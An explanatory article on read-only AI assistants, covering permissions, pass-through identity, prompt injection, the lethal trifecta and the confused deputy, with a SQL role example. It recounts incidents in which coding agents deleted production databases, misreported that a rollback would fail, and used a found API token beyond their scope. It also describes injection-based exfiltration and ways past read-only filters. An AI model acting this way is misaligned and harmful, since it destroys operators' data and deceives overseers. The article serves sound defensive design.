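# Read-only AI assistants: permissions, approved data and limits on what their answers can trigger

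## What a read-only assistant is and what it is meant to prevent

A read-only assistant is a language-model assistant that can query approved data but has no permission to change systems or start actions. Organisations deploy these assistants so that employees can search databases and document stores in ordinary language without putting business records at risk of alteration. The assistant is read-only because of the credentials it connects with, so the same model with different credentials could delete the tables it now only reads.

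A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an assistant when a developer connects it to ordinary software that offers it tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that might contain the tool's name and a database query. A tool server, the program between the model and the data source, runs the query and returns the result as text for the model to process. Many tool servers follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as models that work for a user by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". A read-only assistant works the same way, except that none of its tools should be able to change anything.

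For example, an analyst at an online shop covers the northern region and may see only that region's data. The analyst asks the assistant which products drew the most refund complaints last month. The shop keeps the relevant data in three tables: orders, customers (with names, email addresses and delivery addresses) and support tickets, which customers write as free text. No column marks a ticket as a refund complaint, so the assistant has to fetch last month's tickets, pick out the ones that complain about refunds, match each to an order and count by product. That may take half a dozen tool calls, all of which only read data.

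One ticket has a few lines about a late parcel, followed by a paragraph addressed to any AI system that processes the ticket. The paragraph tells the system to look up customers' email addresses in every region and send them to an outside web address. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model receives as data contains instructions written for the model to obey. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the system joins everything the model receives into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that models process, and that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its vendor forbids. In the shop, the analyst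 does nothing wrong, and the attacker only has to open a ticket, which requires no account inside the company.

Information security has three aims that are easy to confuse. Integrity means that data stays correct and that only authorised people and programs change it. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to data can see it, and availability means that systems and data are there when people need them. If the assistant deleted a month of orders, it would harm integrity, and also availability once the storefront could not load them. If it showed the analyst a southern customer's address, it would breach confidentiality without changing any data. An inefficient query over the whole orders table could slow the checkout for everyone, which would harm only availability. Removing write permission therefore mainly protects integrity. It gives some protection to availability but almost none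 to confidentiality, because the assistant is still allowed to read data.

Read-only assistants follow the general principle of least privilege. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines this as restricting the access of users "(or processes acting on behalf of users)" to the minimum their tasks require. An assistant is one of these processes. The principle limits what it can read as well as whether it can write. To answer the analyst's question, the assistant needs one region's tickets and orders, but no delivery addresses.

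### Why a permission differs from an instruction

The easiest way to try to make an assistant read-only is to forbid any change in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), but three incidents in 2025 and 2026 show how unreliable such an instruction can be. All three involved coding agents that could write to a production system, meaning a live system that an organisation's customers or operations depend on.

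In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding platform Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but only as an instruction in the conversation. By SaaStr's account, he repeated it many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to SaaStr, the deletion happened because the preview and live versions of the application shared a single database, and the agent had direct access to it.

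Replit responded by enforcing the rule in software. Its documentation now describes separate development and production databases. The coding agent cannot modify the production database, which makes it a read-only assistant for live data. It inspects that database through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no writes.

The second incident involved more human error. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on 26 February 2026. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" listing what exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile,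 he copied over an archive that held the old state file. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current state file with the old one, and said it would run `terraform destroy` because that would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. The old file described the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, his teaching community, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and all automated snapshots, along with two and a half years of students' submissions.

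AWS staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his account, and they restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Of the three cases, this is the weakest evidence of a model disobeying instructions. Grigorev saw that the agent was about to run the command and let it proceed, he blames himself, and the agent had earlier advised him to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate. Fortune (2026) also traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Still, Grigorev meant to remove only duplicates, and the agent's permissions did not enforce that limit. He has since removed the agent's ability to execute commands or write files, and he now reviews each Terraform plan and runs it himself.

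PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy where developers try out changes, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an API token, a digital key that lets one program use another, in an unrelated file and used it to tell the hosting provider Railway to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took about nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration.

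Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the customer's entire account, although narrower tokens were available, and that the API carried out the request as it would have for any authenticated script. Railway also kept disaster backups offsite, and its chief executive confirmed to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that his team restored the data 30 minutes after getting in touch with Crane. Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours so that customers can undo them. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* quotes Crane as saying that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". He argued that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the code that handles destructive requests.

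Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare the three cases and find that in each, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived because of a layer the agent could not reach. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that, in general, a rule that developers train or prompt into a model holds with some probability, which shifts with the input and the context. Even if a model correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. A database account without the right to delete cannot delete anything, whatever text the model has processed.

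That guarantee covers only the account in question. In the PocketOS case, a read-only database login for the agent would have changed nothing, because the agent bypassed the database with a key it found on disk. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may open a system without settling which actions its holder has authority to take. An agent therefore also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Other agents have also used credentials they found. When Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a test database, agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request.

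Despite these recoveries, backups do not make permissions unnecessary. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a television season's finished edit, destroying months of work weeks before release.

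### Four sources of harm

Harm can start from an honest mistake, an injected instruction, a malicious user, or a model that pursues its task past the limits someone set for it. The DataTalks.Club incident was mainly an honest mistake, since the destructive command looked sensible to the person watching. The PocketOS incident looks more like a task pursued too far, because the agent removed an obstacle by means nobody had offered. These categories can overlap, though. The PocketOS agent later produced a statement that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, which would make the incident a mistake as well. Such explanations are poor evidence. Live Science points out that these systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and a furious customer's question invites an apology.

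If an assistant cannot write to a shop's records, it hardly matters why it might try to change them. A shop's AI assistant that cannot delete orders will not delete them by accident, because of instructions planted in a ticket, at an embezzler's request or to make an awkward total come out right. The best argument for the design is that the shop does not have to predict how a model will fail.

The causes matter again when the harm is a disclosure or a wrong answer. A model that counts exchange requests as refund complaints will name the wrong product, and the shop may stop selling a good kettle. If the analyst is about to leave for a competitor, they may ask for the southern region's customer list. This requires no injection, and the outcome depends on whether the assistant has wider access to data than the analyst does. A model that finds the northern data incomplete may also search tables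 outside the scope of the question.

### What remains after the writes are gone

Willison's lethal trifecta is the best-known account of when an injected instruction can lead to data theft. It describes a system that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the model fetch private data and send it to the attacker, a last step known as exfiltration. Willison wrote in June 2025 that researchers had shown the attack within the previous few weeks against Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's MCP server and GitLab's Duo chatbot. Vendors mostly responded by blocking the external communication. He distrusts products that promise to detect malicious instructions, because a determined attacker can keep trying against a filter that catches 95% of attacks.

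Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule and widens it. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and requires supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. Developers can remove A by letting the assistant process messages from trusted senders only, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. They can also restrict C, so that it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. It can browse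 the web first, then work with internal systems once external communication has been permanently disabled.

Because C covers changes of state as well as communication, Meta's rule addresses both theft and sabotage. Meta excludes agent mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation in an agent's answers from the rule's scope, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Two of the four sources of harm, honest mistakes and overzealous pursuit of a task, therefore fall largely outside it.

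The shop assistant has A because customers write the tickets, which it needs to answer the analyst's question. It has B because the customer table is private. Its safety under the rule therefore depends on C, and a ban on writing removes only the first half of C.

Removing write permission also closes some of the channels through which data can leak, because outsiders can read some of what an assistant writes. GitHub's MCP server could read issues that strangers had filed, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes), which an attacker could then inspect for the stolen contents. A similar demonstration on the database platform Supabase used a support ticket to start the attack and the ticket's thread to get the data out, which also required write permission.

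An attacker can also extract data through channels that need no write permission. Willison lists a request to a web service, the loading of an image, and a link for the user to click. Suppose the shop displays the assistant's answers in a browser window that renders images. The planted ticket induces the model to end its answer with an image whose web address contains customers' email addresses. When the browser fetches the image from the attacker's server, the server logs the whole address, and nothing in the shop's database changes. A link achieves the same result if the analyst clicks it.

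A read-only assistant can also disclose data without involving an outsider. If it can query all regions, the analyst can learn about southern customers from an ordinary answer on an internal screen. This is not external communication under either the trifecta or the Rule of Two, and the ban on writing does not prevent it.

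## Whose permissions the assistant uses

Whether the shop's analyst can learn about southern customers through the assistant depends on which identity the query runs under. The analyst first signs in through the company's login service, so the assistant's application knows who is asking. The model writes a tool call, and the application sends it to the tool server with an access token that the login service issued for the analyst. The tool server then connects to the database and runs the query, and the database applies the permissions of the identity used for that connection. If the tool server connected as the analyst, the database returns only northern rows. If it connected with its own account, the database returns everything that account may read.

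The user's identity is easiest to lose at the last connection, between the tool server and the database. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a tool server to accept only tokens meant for it, and forbids token passthrough, in which the server forwards the user's token to another service. The tool server therefore needs a second credential for the database. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the protocol leaves this step to whoever builds the server, and that developers have asked for a standard way to exchange the user's token for one that the next service accepts, a request that is still open. In an analysis quoted in Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977*, the software company Red Hat writes that a tool server should ideally act with the user's permission, but that this is "not guaranteed".

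Some tool servers never receive the user's identity. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier revision, authorisation is optional, and servers that run as local programs take their credentials from the environment, meaning the machine's settings. Those credentials may be the user's own or a shared key that someone copied into a configuration file.

### Three ways to connect

The simplest arrangement is a service account, an identity that belongs to the tool server rather than to a person. An administrator sets it up once, and every employee's questions run through it. This works well if all users are allowed to see the same data. Otherwise, the application has to filter the results itself, and the database's own log shows every query as coming from the same program.

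With pass-through access, the query runs with the permissions of the user who asked. The database can limit the analyst to northern rows and record the analyst's name in its log. The tool server can exchange the token it received for a separate database credential that represents the same person, so pass-through access does not require the token passthrough that MCP forbids.

A delegated token grants fewer rights than the user has. It identifies both the analyst and the assistant acting for them, and might let the assistant read only northern tickets and orders, and only for the next ten minutes. This requires more work, because some service has to set the token's contents, and the tool server or database has to enforce every restriction in it.

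### The confused deputy

A powerful service account recreates the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. His paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the output. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

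The customer had no right to change that file, and the code that wrote the output had been correct before the compiler got its licence. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the licence. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for each request. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Customers could then give the compiler access to a file only if they had that access themselves.

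In the shop, the analyst corresponds to the customer and the tool server to the compiler. If the service account can read all regions, the analyst's request for southern complaints succeeds, because the database checks the account's permissions and not the analyst's. Developers could add a regional filter to each query, but one query without the filter would expose the other regions. If the model writes the filter, the protection again depends on the model following an instruction.

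Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers can repair a classical confused deputy, such as a compiler, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it is open to prompt injection. He therefore advises limiting what the surrounding system can do.

Pass-through access prevents the analyst from using the assistant's wider permissions, but a ticket's author can still exploit the analyst's own. If the planted paragraph causes the model to look up email addresses, the query runs with the analyst's permissions, so the database returns the northern addresses and blocks the southern ones.

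### The intersection rule

A safer rule is to allow a request only if it is within what the user may do (U), what the organisation permits the assistant to do for anyone (A), and what the current task requires (T). In set notation, effective access is U ∩ A ∩ T.

Suppose the analyst's job includes correcting northern orders. Colleagues in other regions also use the assistant, so the shop lets it read tickets and orders everywhere, but no contact details. For the question about refund complaints, the rule gives these results:

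| Request | User allows | Assistant allows | Task requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read last month's northern tickets and orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read northern tickets from three years ago | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read northern customers' email addresses | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read southern tickets and orders | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Correct a northern order | Yes | No | No | Refused |

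The assistant's own permissions (A) exclude writing, so it can't change records even for users who may do so in their own work. The user's permissions (U) prevent a departing analyst who has no access to the southern customer list from getting it through the assistant, however they phrase the request. The task's permissions (T) matter most for prompt injection. If the task is about refund complaints, they block a paragraph planted in the source text from getting the assistant to do something unrelated.

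The task limit also depends on how the assistant does the work. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a system can grant exactly the permissions a plan needs and still grant too much, because another plan would have needed less. In the shop, the assistant could match tickets to orders by order number or through customers' email addresses. If both methods work, the analyst's question doesn't require access to email addresses. Zhou and Zhang write the condition as A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the existing grant. The agent should look for a plan that meets this condition among those that would do the job well enough, and ask for more permissions only if it finds none.

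Pass-through access alone applies only the first of the three limits, U. It exposes everything the user can read, including data they no longer need or never should have had. Employees who change teams often keep their old rights. Without an assistant, this excess access may do little harm, because the employee does not know that a table exists or how to query it. An assistant that searches every table and writes the queries itself removes that obstacle for both the employee and anyone whose planted text reaches the model.

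### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI runs pass-through access on an unusually large scale. In January 2026, *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) described an assistant for a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users and over 600 petabytes of data in 70,000 datasets. By May, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, the platform had about 4,000 users and 1.5 exabytes in 90,000 datasets. Employees query the agent, which OpenAI calls Kepler, in Slack, on a web page, in coding tools or in the company's internal version of ChatGPT. Kepler finds tables that are likely to be relevant, writes and runs database queries in SQL, and tries again if a result looks wrong.

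Xu and colleagues call the agent's access "strictly pass-through". Emma Tang, who heads OpenAI's data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that the agent always uses the employee's personal token. In the conference talk *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, Xu explained that if an employee lacks access to a table, the agent tells them which access group to join or uses a similar table that they may query.

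The personal token governs live queries, but the agent also uses material that OpenAI prepares in advance. It learns how to use tables partly from past queries. Their text may contain customer identifiers, so OpenAI removes these before adding the queries to the agent's knowledge. A separate retrieval service checks permissions on Slack threads and documents. *How OpenAI Built Their Self-Service AI Data Agent*, a case study by OpenMetadata, whose data catalogue OpenAI uses, says the agent's displayed reasoning also needs permission checks because it can reveal restricted data.

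A personal token does not control who sees the answer. Tang said the agent appears only in private channels or in a user's own interface. But members of a private channel can have different rights. Xu said that for wider audiences on Slack, OpenAI passes results through a service that detects and redacts personal information. The agent links to the full results on a page that checks each viewer's permissions.

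An early design mistake shows how a model can end up choosing whose permissions apply. The agent had several near-identical tools, some of which used a service's credentials and others the user's. Xu reported that the model could not reliably tell them apart and that the team reduced the set, from about 40 tools to 13 according to ByteByteGo. Xu described this as an accuracy problem and mentioned no leak. Still, if two tools reach the same data with different rights, the model's choice of tool determines which rights apply, which is a good reason to offer only the one that uses the user's identity.

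The agent is not strictly read-only. VentureBeat reports that it can write only to a temporary test schema, a separate area of the database that OpenAI wipes periodically and that users cannot share. This exception does little to undermine the rule's purpose, since nobody's work should depend on temporary tables that colleagues cannot open.

Its memory is a more serious exception. The agent suggests corrections to save, such as the right filter for a certain product, and a user confirms them. Xu and colleagues say users can save these for themselves or for the whole company. A wrong company-wide memory could change the figures that other employees receive without altering any table. Xu acknowledged that bad memories occur and said the team inspects and prunes them. The agent is best described as read-only for OpenAI's business data, but with a writable memory. All these accounts rely on OpenAI's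 own engineers, and the evaluations they describe check whether the agent's queries are correct, not whether it respects permissions.

### Token lifetime and revocation

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so an attacker who copies one from a log can use it until it expires. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, an authorisation server in the current MCP arrangement issues short-lived tokens, each valid for a single tool server. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends refresh tokens, which let an application obtain a new access token without another login, and incremental authorisation, which adds permissions as they become necessary. A token can also be tied to a private key that the client must use to sign each request. Hagverdiyev (2026) built such a system in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, and it passed all eight of his checks, including one with a stolen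 token and no key.

The model should never receive a token, since injected text could make it print whatever is in its context. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials. The model proposes an operation, and the intermediary carries it out if the user's grant allows it. The shop's tool server can do this by adding the database credential after the model has written the query. This protects only the credentials the intermediary holds, not keys left in files, as in the PocketOS case.

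Revoking access has limits too. If the analyst moves to another team at noon, the shop can block further reads of northern data, but Zhou and Zhang explain that this does not cancel a request another service is already carrying out, erase results the assistant has stored, or recall an answer someone has received. The shop would also have to clear saved conversations and cached results.

### Permissions derived from the task

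The task is the hardest of the three limits to write down. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no such developer and that its purpose changes with each request. They give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for software projects, and then to summarise it. Only the first task needs write access to a comment box. Clearing the agent's context between the tasks is secure but discards useful work. Keeping the context means deciding on new permissions when it already contains untrusted text.

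*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a rule similar to the intersection rule. An agent received a permission only if its department could have it, a small language model predicted from the task description that the task needed it, and no company rule forbade the combination. The test used 600 tasks at an invented company with 15 kinds of permission, weighted by risk. Compared with granting everything, the department limits removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. Adding the task prediction raised this to 84.4%, which suggests that limits based on a person's role leave most unnecessary access in place.

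But the combined system also withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of the 100 test tasks, and those removals count towards the 84.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that Noyan also tried as the predictor, withheld something necessary in 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but granted more unnecessary permissions. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of 0.90, and no configuration met both conditions. A single permission to read all database contents caused 34% of the remaining weighted excess, and Noyan proposes splitting it by the sensitivity of the data. This is the central difficulty for a read-only assistant, since nearly everything it does falls under that one permission.

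Task limits work well when they are correct. Hagverdiyev had five small open models carry out tasks with files, calendars, email and payments, and planted text to divert them. He recorded each model's next request and submitted it both with a broad token and with tokens limited to the task. With the broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' valid decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With the limited tokens, the same decisions led to no harmful actions, and the system refused no request that the task allowed. However, Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task himself, and the attacks involved actions outside those permissions. The result therefore shows that enforcement works, but not whether software could produce equally good limits from an analyst's question.

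Even when a policy is correct, the credential issued under it can leave out the policy's restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still deliver anything to anyone. The shop would make the same mistake if it approved reading last month's northern tickets and issued a token for reading any ticket.

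### Mandatory policies and their authors

Another approach applies the same rules to every request, whatever the task. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that users and programs cannot relax. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents in SEAgent, a system described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. SEAgent labels each tool and data source by properties such as sensitivity and trustworthiness, and records how information moves between them. One rule blocks any tool above low sensitivity once the agent has retrieved content from an untrusted document store.

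On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, injected instructions succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In a separate test of harmless tasks, Ji and colleagues found only two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. With SEAgent's memory component switched on, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and on tasks with two tools it fell from 74.39% to 50%. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so an action goes unchecked if its rule is forgotten, whereas a database role refuses any action it has not been given permission for.

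The rule about untrusted content would cause problems for the shop, because its assistant has to process tickets from strangers and then look up orders. If the shop labelled the tickets as untrusted and the order lookup as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block the analyst's legitimate question. David C recommends a similar principle, that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. Under that principle, the assistant would have only a customer's rights after processing one ticket.

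Someone has to write these labels and rules. Ji and colleagues suggest that developers and service providers who know the tools write the labels, although in their tests a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. Noyan wrote his rules by hand from an invented company's policy document. Without the task prediction, those rules blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments, mostly because they removed one permission whenever the department also held another that the task did not use.

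*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that ordinary users are poorly suited to set an AI agent's permissions. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action separately, and 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

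An analyst is even less suited to setting the limits on their own assistant, since the limits may be there to restrain them. The managers responsible for the tickets and orders are better placed to decide what each kind of question requires, but they can do so only if the shop's permissions treat refund complaints separately from delivery addresses.

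## Where the ban on writing is enforced

Once the shop limits its assistant to reading, some component has to block writes. The shop can combine several such components. The strength of each depends largely on who or what can change its rule, and especially on whether a query written by the model can.

| Enforcement point | What it checks | Who or what can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing; it only influences what the model writes | The operator and, in effect, any text that reaches the model |
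| List of tools | Which tools the model can call | Whoever configures the tool server |
| Query filter | The text or structure of each query | The tool server's developers and administrators |
| Read-only transaction | Whether a statement would change stored data | In standard PostgreSQL, a query in the same session |
| Database role | Whether this identity holds the permission a statement needs | Database administrators and owners of the data |
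| Replica or snapshot | Whether this copy accepts writes, and from whom | Whoever administers the copy |

Suppose a customer opens a ticket that tells any AI system to mark the customer's order as refunded. The assistant fetches the ticket to answer an analyst's question about refund complaints, and the model follows that instruction by writing an `UPDATE`, the SQL statement that changes existing rows.

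### The prompt and the list of tools

The system prompt forbids changes, but the model may follow the ticket instead, and no software consults the prompt before running the tool call.

The list of tools is a firmer limit, because the model cannot call a tool that the server does not offer. Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode* describes a tool server that, by default, does not load its tools for inserting, replacing or deleting documents. The tool server from Neo4j, another database company, has read-only mode off by default, but stops offering its tool for writing to the database when an operator turns the mode on. If the shop's assistant could issue refunds only through a refund tool, removing that tool would stop the attempt at this point.

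However, the shop's assistant has a general tool for running SQL, and the model can use it to run an `UPDATE`, which changes data, as easily as a `SELECT`, which reads it. Supabase offers a similar tool, so its read-only mode runs all SQL as a user with read-only permissions in PostgreSQL, the open-source database on which Supabase is built. The mode also disables 11 other tools that make changes, including those that alter the database's structure or pause a project.

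Supabase recommends read-only mode, but a parameter in the web address that connects the assistant to the server turns it on, and anyone who can edit that address can remove the parameter. The mode also doesn't limit what the assistant can read. Unless the operator names a single project, the server can reach every project in the account.

### Labels that describe a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool server attach a read-only hint to a tool, which states that the tool does not modify its environment. The hint describes the tool but does not enforce a read-only mode. In a post on these hints, the MCP maintainers (2026) warn that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files. Applications must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a tool has no hint, the protocol assumes that it can make destructive changes.

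Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 sampled tools had none. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found at least one label on 74% of 98,291 tools. A single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools counted and labelled every one of them; 52.8% of the remaining tools had at least one label. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any tools, so their census does not show how many labels are accurate.

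A label affects safety only if the user's application acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 open-source applications and developer kits handle an ordinary MCP tool call. By default, 32 had no approval step, and in 39 a label marking a tool as destructive made no difference. Microsoft's code editor VS Code requires approval, except for tools marked read-only. If someone gave the shop's SQL tool that label, VS Code would run the `UPDATE` without the analyst's approval. The label would be accurate only if another layer blocked every write.

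### Filters that inspect the query

A query filter checks the SQL before the tool server sends it to the database. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes an assistant that turns questions into SQL and blocks nine kinds of statement, including insert, update, delete and drop. The developer kakakakakku (2026) tried to insert an employee record through Amazon's Postgres tool server and received an error stating that the tool allowed only read-only queries. A filter like this should also catch the planted `UPDATE`, which is not disguised.

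A disguised write is harder to catch because SQL has many ways to change data, and the filter's developers have to anticipate all of them. In September 2026 Amazon disclosed two flaws in the filter of that same Postgres server. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the filter's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so SQL planted in user-submitted content could modify data despite the read-only limit. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the server's default read-only mode: a crafted export statement could run operating-system commands on the database's host machine. This worked only on customer-managed databases where the server's role had administrator rights or specific permission to run programs. Amazon fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7.

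Other filters have failed in similar ways:

- Amazon's MySQL server could let a forbidden statement through if it contained inline comments, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026). Amazon calls this server's read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard".
- The filter in Amazon's DocumentDB server missed two query stages that write their results to the database, as AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) explains.
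- Akamai found a server for the Pinot database that checked only whether a query began with `SELECT`. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes the same check in another server, where more statements could follow the first.
- Postgres MCP Pro checked the names of functions in most parts of a query but not in the part that lists its data sources. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* warns that attackers could use this gap to read files, a breach of confidentiality that involves no write.

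A filter can also stop running. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) describes a server that runs commands on Amazon's cloud and can check each one against a security policy. If the server failed to load the policy data at start-up, it accepted commands without checking them until someone restarted it. A filter should refuse every query when it cannot load its rules.

### Read-only transactions

A transaction is a group of statements that a database either completes or undoes as a unit. Inside a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL rejects any statement that would change an ordinary table. If the filter misses the `UPDATE`, the database returns an error.

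A database enforces a read-only transaction after parsing each statement, so disguising a write does not help. However, a query can end the transaction. Anthropic's reference Postgres server, a sample tool server for developers, relied on this check alone. It opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's query and rolled the transaction back. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the server accepted several statements in one query, so the first could end the transaction and the next would run outside it with all the permissions of the server's database account.

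Datadog's fix sends each query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one SQL statement, and discards the connection afterwards. A researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the code and archived the project in May 2025 but did not publish a corrected package. In August the vulnerable package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

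Datadog strongly recommends a restricted database role, but shows that it would not have solved the whole problem. The server reused open connections for different users. After closing the transaction, an attacker could cut a connection's query time limit to one millisecond, and other users' slower queries on that connection would fail until the server recycled it. The role would not prevent this, because changing the time limit requires no permission to write data.

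PostgreSQL can make new transactions read-only by default, but a session can switch this off. The configuration guide PostgreSQLCO.NF calls the default "not really a security setting". Arye (2025), in *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, asked PostgreSQL's developers for a connection that stays read-only whatever SQL the AI runs. Bruce Momjian, one of the developers, agreed that PostgreSQL should have such an option. Eisentraut (2026) objected in the same thread that read-only mode is "a transaction property, not an access control system", and that permissions should control access. Freund (2026) replied that permissions do not cover every need. Before a planned shutdown, for example, an administrator may want to stop all writes for a few minutes without rewriting everyone's permissions.

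Eisentraut's argument is stronger for an assistant with a fixed job, because the ban is permanent and applies to one identity. A read-only mode that a query cannot undo is still useful as a second barrier. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes such a mode for Google's hosted version of PostgreSQL. An administrator can set it to "locked" in the connection details, and nobody can change it for the rest of the session.

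### The database role

A database role is an identity with a list of permissions that the database checks for each statement. In both of its Postgres notices, Amazon calls a dedicated role with only the necessary permissions "the strongest control", because it applies regardless of what SQL reaches the database. For read-only use, Amazon recommends allowing the role to connect, use the necessary schemas (named groups of tables and views) and select data, and setting its transactions to read-only. It also recommends keeping the filter as an additional defence.

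The shop can create this role for the analyst's sessions through the assistant:

```sql
CREATE ROLE analyst_assistant LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 2;

GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO analyst_assistant;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA assistant TO analyst_assistant;
GRANT SELECT ON assistant.northern_orders,
                assistant.northern_tickets
  TO analyst_assistant;

ALTER ROLE analyst_assistant SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
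ALTER ROLE analyst_assistant SET statement_timeout = '10s';
```

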